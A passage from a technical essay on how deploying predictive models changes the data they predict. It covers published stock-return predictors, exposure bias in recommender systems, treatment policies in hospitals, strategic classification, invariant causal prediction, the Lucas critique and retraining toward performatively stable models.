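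The gap between the end of a sample and publication makes it possible to separate the effect of luck from that of publication. Researchers selected the predictors for their returns in the original sample, so luck inflates only those returns. That inflation should vanish when the sample ends, even if the paper is never published. After publication, investors can read about the predictor and trade on it, which pushes up the prices of stocks with high predicted returns and lowers their later returns. The 26% decline therefore estimates the effect of luck and other statistical biases, and the further 32 percentage points estimate the effect of publication.

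McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as an upper bound on statistical bias, because some traders probably saw the working papers and began trading early. The 32 points are therefore a lower bound on the response to publication. They also consider whether the returns are a reward for bearing risk. If so, publication should not change the returns, because investors who learned of the reward would still not want the risk. The further decline after publication counts against risk as the full explanation, though the returns did not disappear.

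Other changes after publication suggest that investors were responding to it. Trading volume rose in the affected stocks, and short sellers focused more on the stocks predicted to do poorly. Returns were lower in portfolios that were cheap to trade. Each portfolio also began to move more closely with those built on other published predictors, as one would expect if the same investors were now trading them all. Luck doesn't explain these changes. The paper also found that returns fell most for the predictors with the highest original returns, but luck could explain that, since those predictors had probably been the luckiest.

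Publication dates were not random, and returns might have shrunk anyway as trading became cheaper over these decades. McLean and Pontiff report that the decline remains after controlling for a general time trend and for shocks common to all predictors in a given month. A different cause that happened to affect each predictor around the time of its own publication could still produce the same pattern. The publication date is also a rough proxy for when investors learned of a predictor, but using the date the paper first appeared online gave the same results.

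The exact split is less certain than the overall pattern. In a May 2013 draft, McLean and Pontiff used 82 predictors and found a decline of about 10% before publication, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and about 35% afterwards. The decline before publication, which is the part that could be due to luck, had more than doubled by the final version. The further decline after publication rose from about 25 percentage points to 32, and was the larger of the two in both versions.

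If a backtest of a published predictor uses only data from before publication, every month in the test comes from a market in which few competitors knew about the predictor. Extending the test past publication can reveal the decline in the predictor's performance, but only because investors have by then acted on the research.

### Clicks on what an earlier system displayed

A related problem affects recommender systems, which choose the films, articles or products that a website shows each user. Researchers usually test these systems offline, on logs of past clicks. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) explains that other teams can repeat an offline test on the same data, while academics largely lack access to live experiments. But the users in those logs could only click on items that an earlier system had shown them, which is known as exposure bias.

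A small example shows how badly backtesting can mislead. In 1,000 visits, a news site's old system showed article A 900 times and article B 100 times. Readers clicked on A in 10% of the visits where it appeared and on B in 20%, so the log holds 90 clicks on A and 20 on B. An analyst compares a new system that always recommends A with one that always recommends B, scoring each by the share of logged clicks it would have predicted.

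| | Always A | Always B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of logged clicks predicted | 90 / 110 = 82% | 20 / 110 = 18% |
| Clicks if used for 1,000 visits | 100 | 200 |

The system that would get half as many clicks has the higher offline score, mostly because it resembles the old one. Splitting the log by date wouldn't help if the old system ran throughout. Reweighting the clicks by how often each article appeared would correct the comparison here, but if the old system had never displayed B, the log would contain no information about it.

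This also happens outside toy examples. *Towards Robust Offline Evaluation* (Khatami, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes notifications sent under a daily limit that reset each morning. Events early in the day were more likely to fit under the limit and reach users, and the system began to give early events higher relevance scores.

Khatami and colleagues also used a public dataset in which 290 people rated coats, some they chose themselves and some assigned at random. They trained a model on the ratings of self-chosen coats and tested it on both kinds. Its recall, the share of well-liked coats it identified, was 0.70 on the self-chosen coats but only 0.22 on the random ones. Its AUC was slightly lower on the self-chosen coats, at 0.75 compared with 0.79. The bias in this dataset comes from users' choices rather than a model's, but the results show that a biased test can make a model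 look better on one measure and worse on another.

Correcting for exposure bias, the old system's influence on the log, still leaves the feedback problem. Even an ideal correction would estimate only how today's users would respond to other items, not how users, writers and advertisers would change after months with the new system.

### A simulated feedback loop

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, studied the longer process in a simulation that became an early reference for this problem. Each simulated community had 100 users with fixed tastes. In each round, ten new items appeared, and each user picked one item based on their own tastes and the items' positions in the recommended list. An item in second place got 57% of the weight of an equally attractive item in first.

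Chaney and colleagues compared four common kinds of recommender with random recommendations and with ideal ones based on the users' true tastes. In one version, they trained each system once, after 50 rounds, and observed it for another 50. In the other, they trained it after ten rounds and retrained it in each of the remaining 90, on data that its own recommendations had influenced.

They measured how alike users' behaviour had become by the overlap between the items that pairs of users chose. When a system was trained only once, users with similar tastes became slightly more alike than under ideal recommendations, but this difference then faded. With repeated retraining, every system except the random one kept users more alike than their tastes warranted, without a matching increase in the value they got from their choices. The users who got the least value tended to be those whose behaviour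 had converged most.

The paper also argues that scores on held-out clicks favour systems similar to the one that produced the log. One example is MovieLens, a film site whose public datasets many researchers use. The site recommends films by collaborative filtering, which infers a user's tastes from other users' behaviour, so new collaborative filters will probably do well on its data. This is plausible and follows the same logic as the A and B example, but the simulation measured convergence and value to users, not the size of the advantage on MovieLens.

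### Offline scores against live results

Kruse, Tofteskov and colleagues (2026) tested ZoRRO, a simple recommender that favours recent articles similar to those a reader has already opened. On logged data it beat a neural network called NRMS, with an AUC of 0.638 against 0.625. The team then ran both live on the Danish news site Ekstra Bladet for six days in November 2024, displaying about 1.6 million recommendations from each. NRMS did better in this test, where readers clicked on 4.33% of its recommendations and 4.19% of ZoRRO's.

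The reversal can't be attributed to feedback, because the offline and live tests differed in other ways. The offline data came mostly from the front page, whereas the live recommendations appeared further down and drew on a list of articles that kept changing. Kruse and colleagues suggest that favouring recent news may have helped more offline than live. AUC and click rate also measure different things. The experiment didn't separate these causes, and six days is a short time for readers' habits to change.

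News made up 47% of ZoRRO's top recommendations and 21% of those from NRMS, which recommended more sport. Even with nearly equal click rates, a model trained on ZoRRO's logs would learn from clicks on a different mix of articles than one trained on NRMS's logs.

Offline scores sometimes predict live results. In *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, Wilm and Normann (2025) divided users of the German shopping site OTTO into five groups and gave each a different setting of the same model. Over 26.5 million displayed recommendations, a 1% increase in offline recall was associated with a 0.9% increase in the click rate. But the test covered only variants of one model on one site over two weeks. The result supports using recall to choose between similar settings, but it is weaker evidence for using recall to decide whether to replace one kind of system with another.

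A study from Meta provides evidence that the surrounding system adapts to a new model. *Impression Share Prediction* (Malmir, Nassif and colleagues, 2026) forecasts how new ranking models would divide displays among campaigns with different goals, such as clicks or video views. The model in use gradually draws down the campaigns' limited capacity. For models new to the forecaster, a standard method did 20.5% worse in their first hour live than guessing the historical average. The authors attribute this partly to capacity figures that still reflected the previous model. After a week, the same method did 37.9% better than the historical average. Adding two hours of recent history made the first-hour forecasts 22.1% better than that average, but the forecaster had been trained on live tests of earlier models.

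An unusually successful offline score for a chat assistant also depended on live tests. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, fitted a correction that translated offline scores into the changes in use seen in live experiments with other versions of the assistant. In 113 later comparisons, the raw score got the direction of the change wrong 31 times, and the corrected score never did.

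### What a simulator adds

A simulator can include the response that a replay leaves out. When a simulated user clicks on an item, the click enters the next round's training data, and when a simulated fund buys shares, the price can rise. *T-RECS* (2021) provides a general tool for such experiments on recommenders and includes Chaney and colleagues' set-up as one of its cases. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) replaced the user with a language model and asked it which of two lists a given person would prefer.

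Simulated people respond however the simulator's author assumes they will. The language-model study assumes that people will prefer items similar in meaning to those they liked before, and proposes its method as a filter before a live test, not a substitute for one. Chaney and colleagues assume that tastes stay fixed, so their simulation can show people's choices becoming more alike but cannot show recommendations changing their tastes. They also tried other rules for how strongly an item's position in the list affects choice, and their results held. Such checks make a simulation more convincing, but they cover only the alternatives its author thought to try.

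In the trading example, the result depends on one assumed number, the effect of the fund's own orders on the price it gets. If buying or selling 100,000 shares worsens the fund's average price by 1 cent, a simulator will report a profit of $3,000 a trade. At 4 cents, it will report a loss of $3,000 from the same recorded prices and the same signal. Trying a range of values would show that the fund breaks even at 2.5 cents, but the fund would need evidence from real orders to find out whether the actual effect is above or below that.

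## When a correlation survives being acted on

Many predictions stay accurate however many people act on them. A falling barometer precedes a storm whether or not fishing boats stay in port. A trading fund's orders, however, move the prices it is trying to predict. Whether a prediction stays accurate depends on what people do in response and what their actions affect, and a short formula expresses this relationship exactly.

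### The policy formula

Let x be a case's features and Y its outcome. P(Y | x) is the frequency of the outcome among cases with features x, and a model does well in cross-validation if it matches this frequency in the old data. The frequency depends on how people were treating such cases at the time. If a hospital gave some patients with features x intensive care and others ordinary care, P(death | x) combines the death rates of both groups.

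Write π(a | x) for the share of cases with features x that receive action a under policy π. Write P(Y | x, do(a)) for the frequency of the outcome if someone gave action a to every case with features x. The frequency under the policy then follows in three steps:

1. Split the cases with features x by the action they receive. A share π(a | x) receives a.
2. If the policy picks actions using only x, and perhaps chance, the cases that receive a are a fair sample of all cases with features x. The outcome therefore occurs among them with frequency P(Y | x, do(a)).
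3. Weight each frequency by its share and add them up.

The result is

P_π(Y | x) = Σₐ π(a | x) · P(Y | x, do(a)).

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) uses the version of the formula with two actions, giving or withholding a treatment. A new policy changes the weights π(a | x). The other terms describe what each action does to cases with features x, and are assumed to be the same under every policy.

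To forecast P_π before deployment, an analyst needs those other terms. The old records instead contain P(Y | x, a), the frequency of the outcome among the cases that received a. The two are equal if, among cases with the same x, no hidden factor influenced both the past action and the outcome. Doctors often treat the patients who look worst. If nobody records how patients looked, the condition fails, and treated patients may die more often than untreated ones even when the treatment helps.

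The old policy must also have used action a on such cases at least sometimes. In van Amsterdam and colleagues' setting, the hospital had treated either everyone or no one, so its records contain no cases of the alternative.

### Three ways to leave the frequency unchanged

With two actions, the formula reduces to a product. Let π(x) be the share of cases with features x that get the treatment. Then

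change in P(Y | x) = [π_new(x) − π_old(x)] × [P(Y | x, do(treat)) − P(Y | x, do(don't treat))].

The change is zero only if one of the brackets is zero, which means that either the policy treats the same share of these cases as before or the treatment does not change how often they have the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues derive the same two conditions in a theorem about models that stay calibrated after deployment. In the earlier hospital example, neither bracket was zero for patients with the blood marker, because doctors began treating them and the treatment worked.

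With three or more actions, the effects can also cancel. Suppose every patient with features x used to receive standard care, and 20% of them died. The hospital now gives half of them a drug under which 10% die, and the other half a drug under which 30% die. The overall death rate is still 20%. Effects can cancel with a single treatment too, if it saves as many of these patients as it kills. An unchanged frequency is therefore weak evidence that a policy did nothing.

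The conditions apply separately at each x, so a correlation can survive for some cases and fail for others. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) simulates an alarm that has this effect. The risk of a bad outcome rises steadily with a single feature, and staff step in whenever the predicted risk exceeds one half, which reduces the actual risk to zero. The old relation between feature and outcome still holds exactly below that threshold, but the cases above it, which had the highest predicted risk, become the safest.

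### Storms and evacuations

A barometer predicts storms without causing them, because low air pressure both lowers its reading and helps storms form. The reading remains a good predictor when people act on it, because closing a harbour doesn't affect the weather. A hidden common cause of the feature and the outcome does no harm here, and Boeken and colleagues' model explicitly allows one. A hidden factor that affects both the action and the outcome is harmful.

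A barometer's needle would stop predicting storms if people turned it by hand. That would be an action on the feature, which the policy formula doesn't cover.

Suppose the barometer is instead used to predict deaths from storms, and a low reading prompts an evacuation. The feature and the storm are the same, but evacuation affects deaths. If severe storms kill 40 people on average when nobody leaves and 4 when most people do, the old correlation between low readings and deaths will no longer hold once the county starts evacuating.

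After twenty years of evacuations, the records show about 4 deaths for each severe storm. They might show 6 for each moderate storm, because nobody evacuates for those. A model fitted to these records will correctly predict fewer deaths when the barometer falls further, and it will stay accurate as long as the county keeps evacuating. If a planner concludes that severe storms are harmless and cancels the evacuation, 40 people will die in the next one.

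### Asthma and pneumonia

In a very similar case from medicine, Cooper and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. One intended use was to decide whom to admit to hospital and whom to treat at home. As Caruana and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible models for healthcare*, one of the methods learned a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and as a result they died at a lower rate than other patients.

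Some invented numbers show how this works:

| | Share in intensive care | Death rate there | Death rate in ordinary care | Overall death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 95% | 4% | 24% | 5% |
| No asthma | 20% | 6% | 11% | 10% |

The last column comes from the policy formula, which gives 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 24% = 5% for the asthmatics. A model that predicts 5% and 10% will be well calibrated in cross-validation and in any hospital that treats similar patients the same way. But if a hospital uses the model to pick out low-risk patients and gives them only ordinary care, the asthmatics' death rate rises to 24%.

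To forecast the 24% death rate, an analyst would need to know how asthmatics fare in ordinary care, and the records may be misleading. Of every 1,000 asthmatics, 50 received ordinary care. If they missed intensive care because the beds were full, about 12 of them died, and 24% is a fair estimate. But if doctors kept them out because they looked well, perhaps only one died. The analyst would then compare a 2% death rate in ordinary care with 4% in intensive care and conclude that sending every asthmatic to an ordinary ward would save lives. Unless someone wrote down how the patients looked, the records would not show that these 50 were unusual.

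Deleting the asthma feature doesn't solve the problem. If one patient in ten has asthma, a model without the feature predicts 9.5% for everyone, still far below 24%. The model may also learn most of the same pattern from other features, such as inhaler prescriptions.

Whether a prediction is useful for a decision depends on which policy it assumes. Boeken and colleagues define a baseline predictor, which gives the risk if nobody uses the system and care goes on as before. For the asthmatics this is 5%. A hospital can use that number to choose who needs extra care on top of what patients already get. But a hospital choosing whose care to cut needs the risk in ordinary care, which is 24% for the asthmatics and 11% for the other patients, so the asthmatics have the higher priority. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that predict this second kind of risk, called prediction-under-intervention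 models, whenever the aim is to improve treatment decisions.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also credit Cooper's study as an early source of the idea that deploying a model is an intervention and so needs to be evaluated with causal methods.

### When people change their features

In the cases so far, somebody acted on the outcome while the features stayed the same. People can also change their own features to get a better score. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner list this as one difference between machine learning and older economic work on forecasts, in which a prediction could change only the outcome.

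*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) gives the example of a software company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Applicants hear about this and contribute more. If contributing makes people better engineers, their skill rises along with their score. If skilled people simply tend to contribute more, applicants' scores rise but their skill doesn't. The paper calls a response "improvement" if it raises the outcome on average, and "gaming" otherwise.

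In their model, each person picks the change in features that gives the largest gain in score after subtracting its cost. One of their examples has three variables, which can stand for practice (X), skill (Y) and contributions (Z):

Y = X + noise, Z = Y + noise.

Practice and both noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Practice is a cause of skill, and contributions are a symptom of it. The best prediction of skill from practice is X. The best prediction from contributions is ⅔Z, because some of any high count is luck. Suppose the company uses one of these scores and every applicant then changes in the same way:

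| What applicants do | Change in skill | Score from practice | Score from contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practise more: X rises by 1, and Y and Z follow | +1 | correct | ⅓ too low |
| Pad their contributions: only Z rises, by 1 | 0 | correct | ⅔ too high |
| Some of both: X rises by ½, Z by 1 in total | +½ | correct | ⅙ too high |

The score based on practice stays accurate under all three responses, because practice is a cause of skill and changing it changes skill by the amount the score predicts. The score based on contributions is badly wrong when applicants change their contributions without changing their skill. It is also slightly wrong when they really do improve. Skill then rises by 1, but the score rises by only ⅔ because its formula still discounts part of the increase as luck. It would stay correct only if skill rose by exactly two thirds as much as contributions.

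The third row illustrates a result in the paper that complicates the usual advice to avoid symptoms. If raising practice and contributions together is easier than raising contributions alone, applicants who care only about their score will do some of both. A company can therefore encourage real improvement with a score based entirely on a symptom, even though the score becomes inaccurate.

The "correct" entries also require that nothing hidden affects both practice and skill. If keen people practise more and also learn faster, the correlation overstates what an extra hour of practice does, and the score will be too high for people who practise only to raise it.

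A company cannot easily learn from its data whether contributions cause skill or are a symptom of it. Miller and colleagues prove that any procedure that reliably designs scores to encourage improvement could also be used to discover which variables cause which, and that is a hard problem. The validation score doesn't help, since it can be the same in either case. Intuition is also unreliable. Miller and colleagues cite evidence that rewarding employees for punctuality doesn't raise productivity, even though it sounds like it would. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) extends the standard methods for handling gaming to cases where changing a feature also changes the outcome, but it describes the field as far from usable in real social settings.

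### Invariant causal prediction

If causes survive where symptoms fail, a natural plan is to build models only from causes. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, supply the theory and a way to find the causes. They consider data from several environments, such as different experiments, places or periods. Suppose that in every environment

Y = g(direct causes of Y, noise),

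where the function g and the distribution of the noise stay the same and the noise is independent of the causes. Then the direct causes predict Y in the same way everywhere, however much the features themselves shift. Economists had a name for this property long before, as Peters and colleagues point out. Haavelmo described relations that stay put when others change as autonomous in 1944.

The method reverses the argument, using stability to look for causes:

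1. Sort the records by environment.
2. For each possible subset of the features, test whether the outcome depends on them in the same way in every environment, with the same coefficients and the same spread of errors.
3. Keep every subset that passes.
4. Report only the features that appear in all the subsets kept.

If the method's assumptions hold and the tests use the 95% level, there is at least a 95% chance that every reported feature is a direct cause. But the method often reports few features or none. If all the environments are alike, for example, even the empty subset passes, so no feature can appear in every subset that passes.

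One of the paper's examples comes from gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied more in cells where researchers had disabled another gene than in undisturbed cells, so the empty subset failed. After accounting for the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, Peters and colleagues found no significant difference between the two sets of cells. YPL273W is therefore a plausible cause of YMR321C's activity.

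All this requires that nobody intervenes on the outcome itself. In the gene experiments that is easy to check, because the researchers know which gene they disabled. But a hospital deploys a mortality model in order to intervene on mortality. Treatment is a direct cause of the outcome, and the model has to predict the outcome before anyone chooses the treatment. If the model leaves treatment out, the relation between the remaining causes and death depends on the treatment policy, as the formula at the start of this section shows.

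In the pneumonia model, for example, asthma is plausibly a cause of death, since it raises the risk in ordinary care from 11% to 24% in the invented numbers. A careful analyst who used only causes as predictors would have kept asthma, and the model would still have predicted a 5% risk.

Peters and colleagues extend their method to cases where someone may have intervened on the outcome in a few of the environments, without the analyst knowing which. The extension works by finding agreement among the rest. It could help with an old dataset in which two hospitals out of thirty had run a special programme, but not with deployment, because people will act on the outcome in the environment where the model has to work. The basic method also assumes that no cycle passes through the outcome, and most of the feedback loops discussed so far contain such a cycle.

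Comparing environments is still useful as a warning. Suppose a second hospital has the same kinds of patients but sends only half of its asthmatics to intensive care. Their death rate will be 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 24% = 14%, compared with 5% at the first hospital. An analyst who fits the model at one hospital and tests it at the other will notice the gap, and may ask whether treatment explains it.

### The Lucas critique

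Economists know the problem mainly through Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), which concerns governments that estimate a relation from past data and then base a policy on it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe how Oskar Morgenstern had already argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would set off activity that changed what it forecast.

His best-known example is the relation between inflation and unemployment. In the 1950s and 1960s, years of higher inflation tended to have lower unemployment, and some economists took this as a menu from which a government could choose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unemployment follows the rule

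unemployment = 6% − ½ × (inflation − expected inflation).

Inflation has averaged 2% for years, so everyone expects 2%. When it unexpectedly rises to 4%, firms mistake the higher prices for stronger demand and hire more people, and unemployment falls from 6% to 5%. An economist who sees this pattern advises the government to hold inflation at 4% permanently. Unemployment falls to 5% at first. Then people come to expect 4% inflation, firms stop mistaking it for stronger demand, and unemployment returns to 6% while inflation stays at 4%.

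No split of the old data could have revealed this, because people expected about 2% inflation in all of those years. Lucas's argument goes further than the pneumonia case, because the effect of 4% inflation depends on whether people expect it, while the policy formula assumes that an action has the same effect under any policy. Even a perfect experiment, in which the government raised inflation in a few randomly chosen years, would measure only the effect of unexpected inflation. Lucas wanted economists to model what a policy doesn't change, such as people's preferences and the technology available to firms, and use that to predict how people would respond to a new policy.

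A bank's credit score could have the same problem. A small trial of a new lending rule shows how applicants behave before they know about the rule, and they may behave differently once it is public.

### Do causal features generalise better in practice?

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the plan of using only causes as predictors on 16 tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They trained models on some groups of people or places and tested them on others. In the diabetes task, for example, the groups differ by race.

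Nastl and Hardt sorted the features of each task with the help of published research and a medical practitioner. They called a feature causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it, and arguably causal if the case is less clear. For diabetes, education and past smoking count as causal. Obesity is only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can also make people gain weight. High blood pressure, like the symptoms above, is anti-causal, meaning that the disease leads to it. The main comparison involved about 42,000 trained models, and the robustness checks another 468,000.

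| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Using all features gave the best accuracy in new domains, within error bars | 16 of 16 |
| Accuracy fell significantly less between domains with all features than with causal ones | 7 of 16 |
| Models with only causal features mostly just predicted the commonest answer | 7 of 16 |
| Adding anti-causal features to causal ones improved accuracy in new domains | 5 of 5 |
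| Special causal learning methods did better than ordinary models with arguably causal features | 0 of 8 |

Invariant causal prediction itself named any causes at all in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt applied it.

Part of this result is unsurprising, because the strictly causal lists were so short that they gave the models little information in any domain. They contained four of 23 features for income and five of 7,491 for hospital deaths. The arguably causal lists are a fairer test, with 15 and 1,445 features for the same two tasks. Models using them were also less accurate than models using every feature, and in 15 of the 16 tasks their loss of accuracy between domains was indistinguishable from that of the full models.

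In theory, causal features give the best worst-case performance when the features may shift by any amount. Nastl and Hardt don't claim to have refuted this, and their simulations confirm that causal features perform better only when the shift is strong. They conclude that ordinary tables of data about people rarely meet the theory's assumptions, but they name the pneumonia task as one where causal methods might still be useful.

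The study also provides almost no evidence about what happens when people act on a model. Its domains differ for reasons unrelated to the models, and nobody changed anyone's treatment, income or schooling because of the models' predictions. A symptom that predicts diabetes equally well in two populations may stop doing so once an insurer starts rewarding people for a low score. The results are still good evidence about moderate drift from outside causes.

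Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that many features labelled causal had not behaved like stable causes. They use plots from Nastl and Hardt's appendix to show, for example, that the relation of race and place of birth to income shifted a lot between domains, while many non-causal features hardly shifted. They suspect mislabelled features or hidden common causes. Their reply helps explain the result but does little to overturn it. If specialists with access to the research literature can't pick out the stable causes in 16 well-studied datasets, an ordinary team is unlikely to do better.

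Machlanski and colleagues add a simulation in which features labelled "non-causal" help to predict the outcome in training but have the opposite effect in the test data. The model with only the causal feature performs better than the model that also uses the others, but it performs worse if the effect doesn't reverse. However, their equation generates the outcome partly from the "non-causal" features, so the simulation shows the value of dropping relations that will reverse, whether or not they are causal. An analyst would still have to know in advance which relations will reverse.

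Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, study how much data an analyst needs to choose a model for a new distribution. They consider linear regression with plenty of data from an old distribution and a few labelled cases from the new one. Causal knowledge, even if incomplete, yields a shortlist of models that might still predict well, and the analyst uses the new cases to choose between them. If the best model's expected squared error on the new distribution is lower than its rival's by Δ, the analyst needs on the order of 1/Δ new cases to exploit the difference. With fewer, no method can do so reliably. Large shifts tend to produce large differences, so causal knowledge helps most when the shift is large.

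When the shift comes from the model's own deployment, those new cases don't exist until people have begun to act on the predictions.

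## Retraining and testing on data the model has already shaped

Once people have acted on a model's predictions for a while, the records contain the effects of those actions. Many organisations then retrain the model on the latest records and cross-validate it again. The new score reflects the effects of deploying the old model, but not those of deploying its replacement.

### Treatment that switches on and off

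Suppose a hospital treats any group of patients whose predicted risk of death is above 40%. In one group, 60% die without treatment and 20% die with it. The hospital fits its first model to records from before it had this rule, and the model predicts 60%. Doctors treat the group, and the death rate falls to 20%. At the end of the year the hospital retrains the model on that year's records. The new model predicts 20%, so treatment stops and the death rate returns to 60%. The third model, trained on the records from this second year, predicts 60% again, as the first did.

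| Year | Prediction | Brier score in cross-validation | Treated? | Death rate | Brier score in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.24 | yes | 20% | 0.32 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.16 | no | 60% | 0.40 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.24 | yes | 20% | 0.32 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.16 | no | 60% | 0.40 |

Every model matches the latest data exactly but is wrong by 40 percentage points the following year. The model that predicts a 20% death rate has the better validation score, because a rarer outcome is easier to predict, but the hospital uses it in the years when most of the group die.

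If θ_old is the model that was in use and θ_new is its replacement, then

cross-validation estimates Risk(θ_new, D(θ_old));
performance in use is Risk(θ_new, D(θ_new)).

Retraining on all the records so far doesn't solve the problem. If every year has the same number of patients, the successive predictions are 60%, 40%, 46.7%, 40%, 44% and 40%. They approach 40%, which is not the death rate in any year, and treatment still switches on and off.

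The hospital could escape the cycle by recording who received treatment. The data from before the rule and from year 1 would then show a 60% death rate without treatment and 20% with it. If nothing else had changed between the two periods, the hospital could see that it should keep treating the group.

### Replacing a score that doctors already use

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) analyse this problem in general in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. They point out that a refitted score estimates patients' risk when doctors have seen the old score and acted on it. If the hospital then replaces the old score with the new one, doctors will act differently and the estimate will no longer apply. For example, a first model predicts a high risk of influenza and prompts widespread vaccination. A second model, fitted to the vaccinated population, predicts a low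 risk, which could make vaccination seem unnecessary.

Liley and colleagues assume that a higher score leads to more intervention, and that more intervention lowers the risk. Exactly one score would then be correct once doctors act on it, and the scores from successive models fall alternately above and below that value. The scores can converge on it if doctors respond gradually, but they end up alternating between two values if doctors respond sharply enough. The theorem assumes smooth responses, so it doesn't strictly cover a rule with a sudden cut-off at 40%, but the behaviour is the same.

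In the gradual case, suppose doctors adjust care so that the death rate is 60% minus half the predicted risk. Successive models predict 60%, 30%, 45%, 37.5% and so on, approaching 40%, where the prediction matches the death rate. The death rate was only 30% in the first year, when doctors were responding to a prediction of 60%. But patients also received more treatment that year, so the comparison doesn't prove that 40% is a poor result for the money. Liley and colleagues construct a case in which retraining converges on a model that is not the best the hospital could do on a fixed budget.

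They also show that a better method of fitting models can make measured performance worse after deployment, because each model is evaluated on data shaped by a different predecessor. A hospital might therefore reject an improved model. For similar reasons, they call a 2019 US proposal to let developers update medical models if they monitored performance "potentially seriously flawed".

One alternative is to keep the old score and add the new one to it. In the treatment example, doctors would keep treating the group because of the first model's 60%, and the second model's 20% would correctly describe the remaining risk. Liley and colleagues warn that repeated additions could become very expensive and that the scores can sometimes behave chaotically. The part of their preprint on this method did not go through peer review. Liley and colleagues also consider withholding the score from a group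 of patients, which amounts to a trial if the hospital chooses the group at random.

### Hardt's stable signal

Feedback can also settle down when a prediction makes its outcome more likely. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies a model in which

mean outcome = αf* + βh.

Here h is the deployed prediction and f* is a stable signal, a part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the prediction. α sets the strength of the signal, and β sets the strength of the feedback. In one of Hardt's examples, a video platform predicts how long people will watch each video and displays the videos with high predictions more prominently. The stable signal might be the quality of the video.

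If α = 1, β = 0.5 and the platform starts with no predictions (h = 0), the first model learns f*. Once the platform deploys it, the mean outcome becomes f* + 0.5f*, so the second model learns 1.5f*. The next two models learn 1.75f* and 1.875f*, and the sequence approaches 2f*. For a video that people would watch for 10 minutes without promotion, the models predict 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75 minutes, approaching 20. In use, the first model's prediction is 5 minutes too low, the second's 2.5 minutes and the third's 1.25, although each model was correct on average in the data used to validate it.

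Other values of β give very different results for the same video:

| β | Successive predictions, in minutes | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 10, 0, 10, 0 | alternates |
| −0.5 | 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 | approaches 6.7 |
| 0.5 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | approaches 20 |
| 1 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | grows without limit |
| 1.5 | 10, 25, 47.5, 81.25 | grows faster and faster |

Each round multiplies the distance from the limit by β, so retraining converges only if β is between −1 and 1. (The growth in the last two rows could not continue in reality, because a video has a fixed length.)

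### Performative stability

The prediction of 20 minutes is performatively stable. When the platform deploys it, people watch for 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 minutes on average, and retraining gives the same model. Because θ_old equals θ_new, cross-validation on the latest data does estimate the deployed risk, as long as nothing else changes.

But the score doesn't reveal the feedback, because people would also watch for 20 minutes if the video were twice as good and the predictions had no effect. Nobody could tell which was true using only records from the stable period.

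A stable model doesn't necessarily have the lowest deployed risk either. In the coin example, with the feature effect μ and the feedback strength ε both at 0.2, retraining gives θ = 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on, approaching 0.25. At θ = 0.25, the model predicts 75% for cases with X = +1, which matches the actual frequency, and the expected squared error is 0.1875. But Perdomo and colleagues show that the deployed risk is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or one third. This model predicts 83% for the same cases when the frequency is 77%, yet its expected squared error is 0.183. The exaggerated prediction makes the outcome less uncertain, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds.

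The treatment example has no stable model. Any prediction above 40% leads to a 20% death rate, and any other prediction leads to 60%. The hospital would minimize its squared error in use by predicting just over 40%. At 41%, the error is 0.204, far below the 0.32 and 0.40 that retraining gives. That prediction is about twice the actual death rate, but it ensures that patients continue to be treated.

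Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges on a unique stable model if

ε × (smoothness / curvature) < 1.

The sensitivity ε is again the most the data can move when the parameters change by one unit. Smoothness limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the data or the parameters change. Curvature is how strongly the loss bends upwards around its lowest point. When curvature is high, a small shift in the data doesn't move the best model far. For a squared-error prediction of a single average, smoothness and curvature are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1, which matches the limit on β in Hardt's model.

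The proof covers losses that are smooth and strongly curved, and Perdomo and colleagues give examples where retraining fails if any one of the conditions is not met. The hospital's rule exceeds the limit on sensitivity, because moving a prediction from 40% to 41% changes the death rate by 40 points. Their theory also implies that when ε is small and the loss is well behaved, every stable model is close to the one with the lowest deployed risk.

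### What regularisation can and cannot fix

Analysts often regularise a model by adding a penalty for large values to the loss, to stop the model from fitting noise. Hardt shows that a penalty can also control feedback. If the platform adds δh² to the squared error, the best prediction changes from the mean outcome to that mean divided by 1 + δ. Retraining then converges if β is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ.

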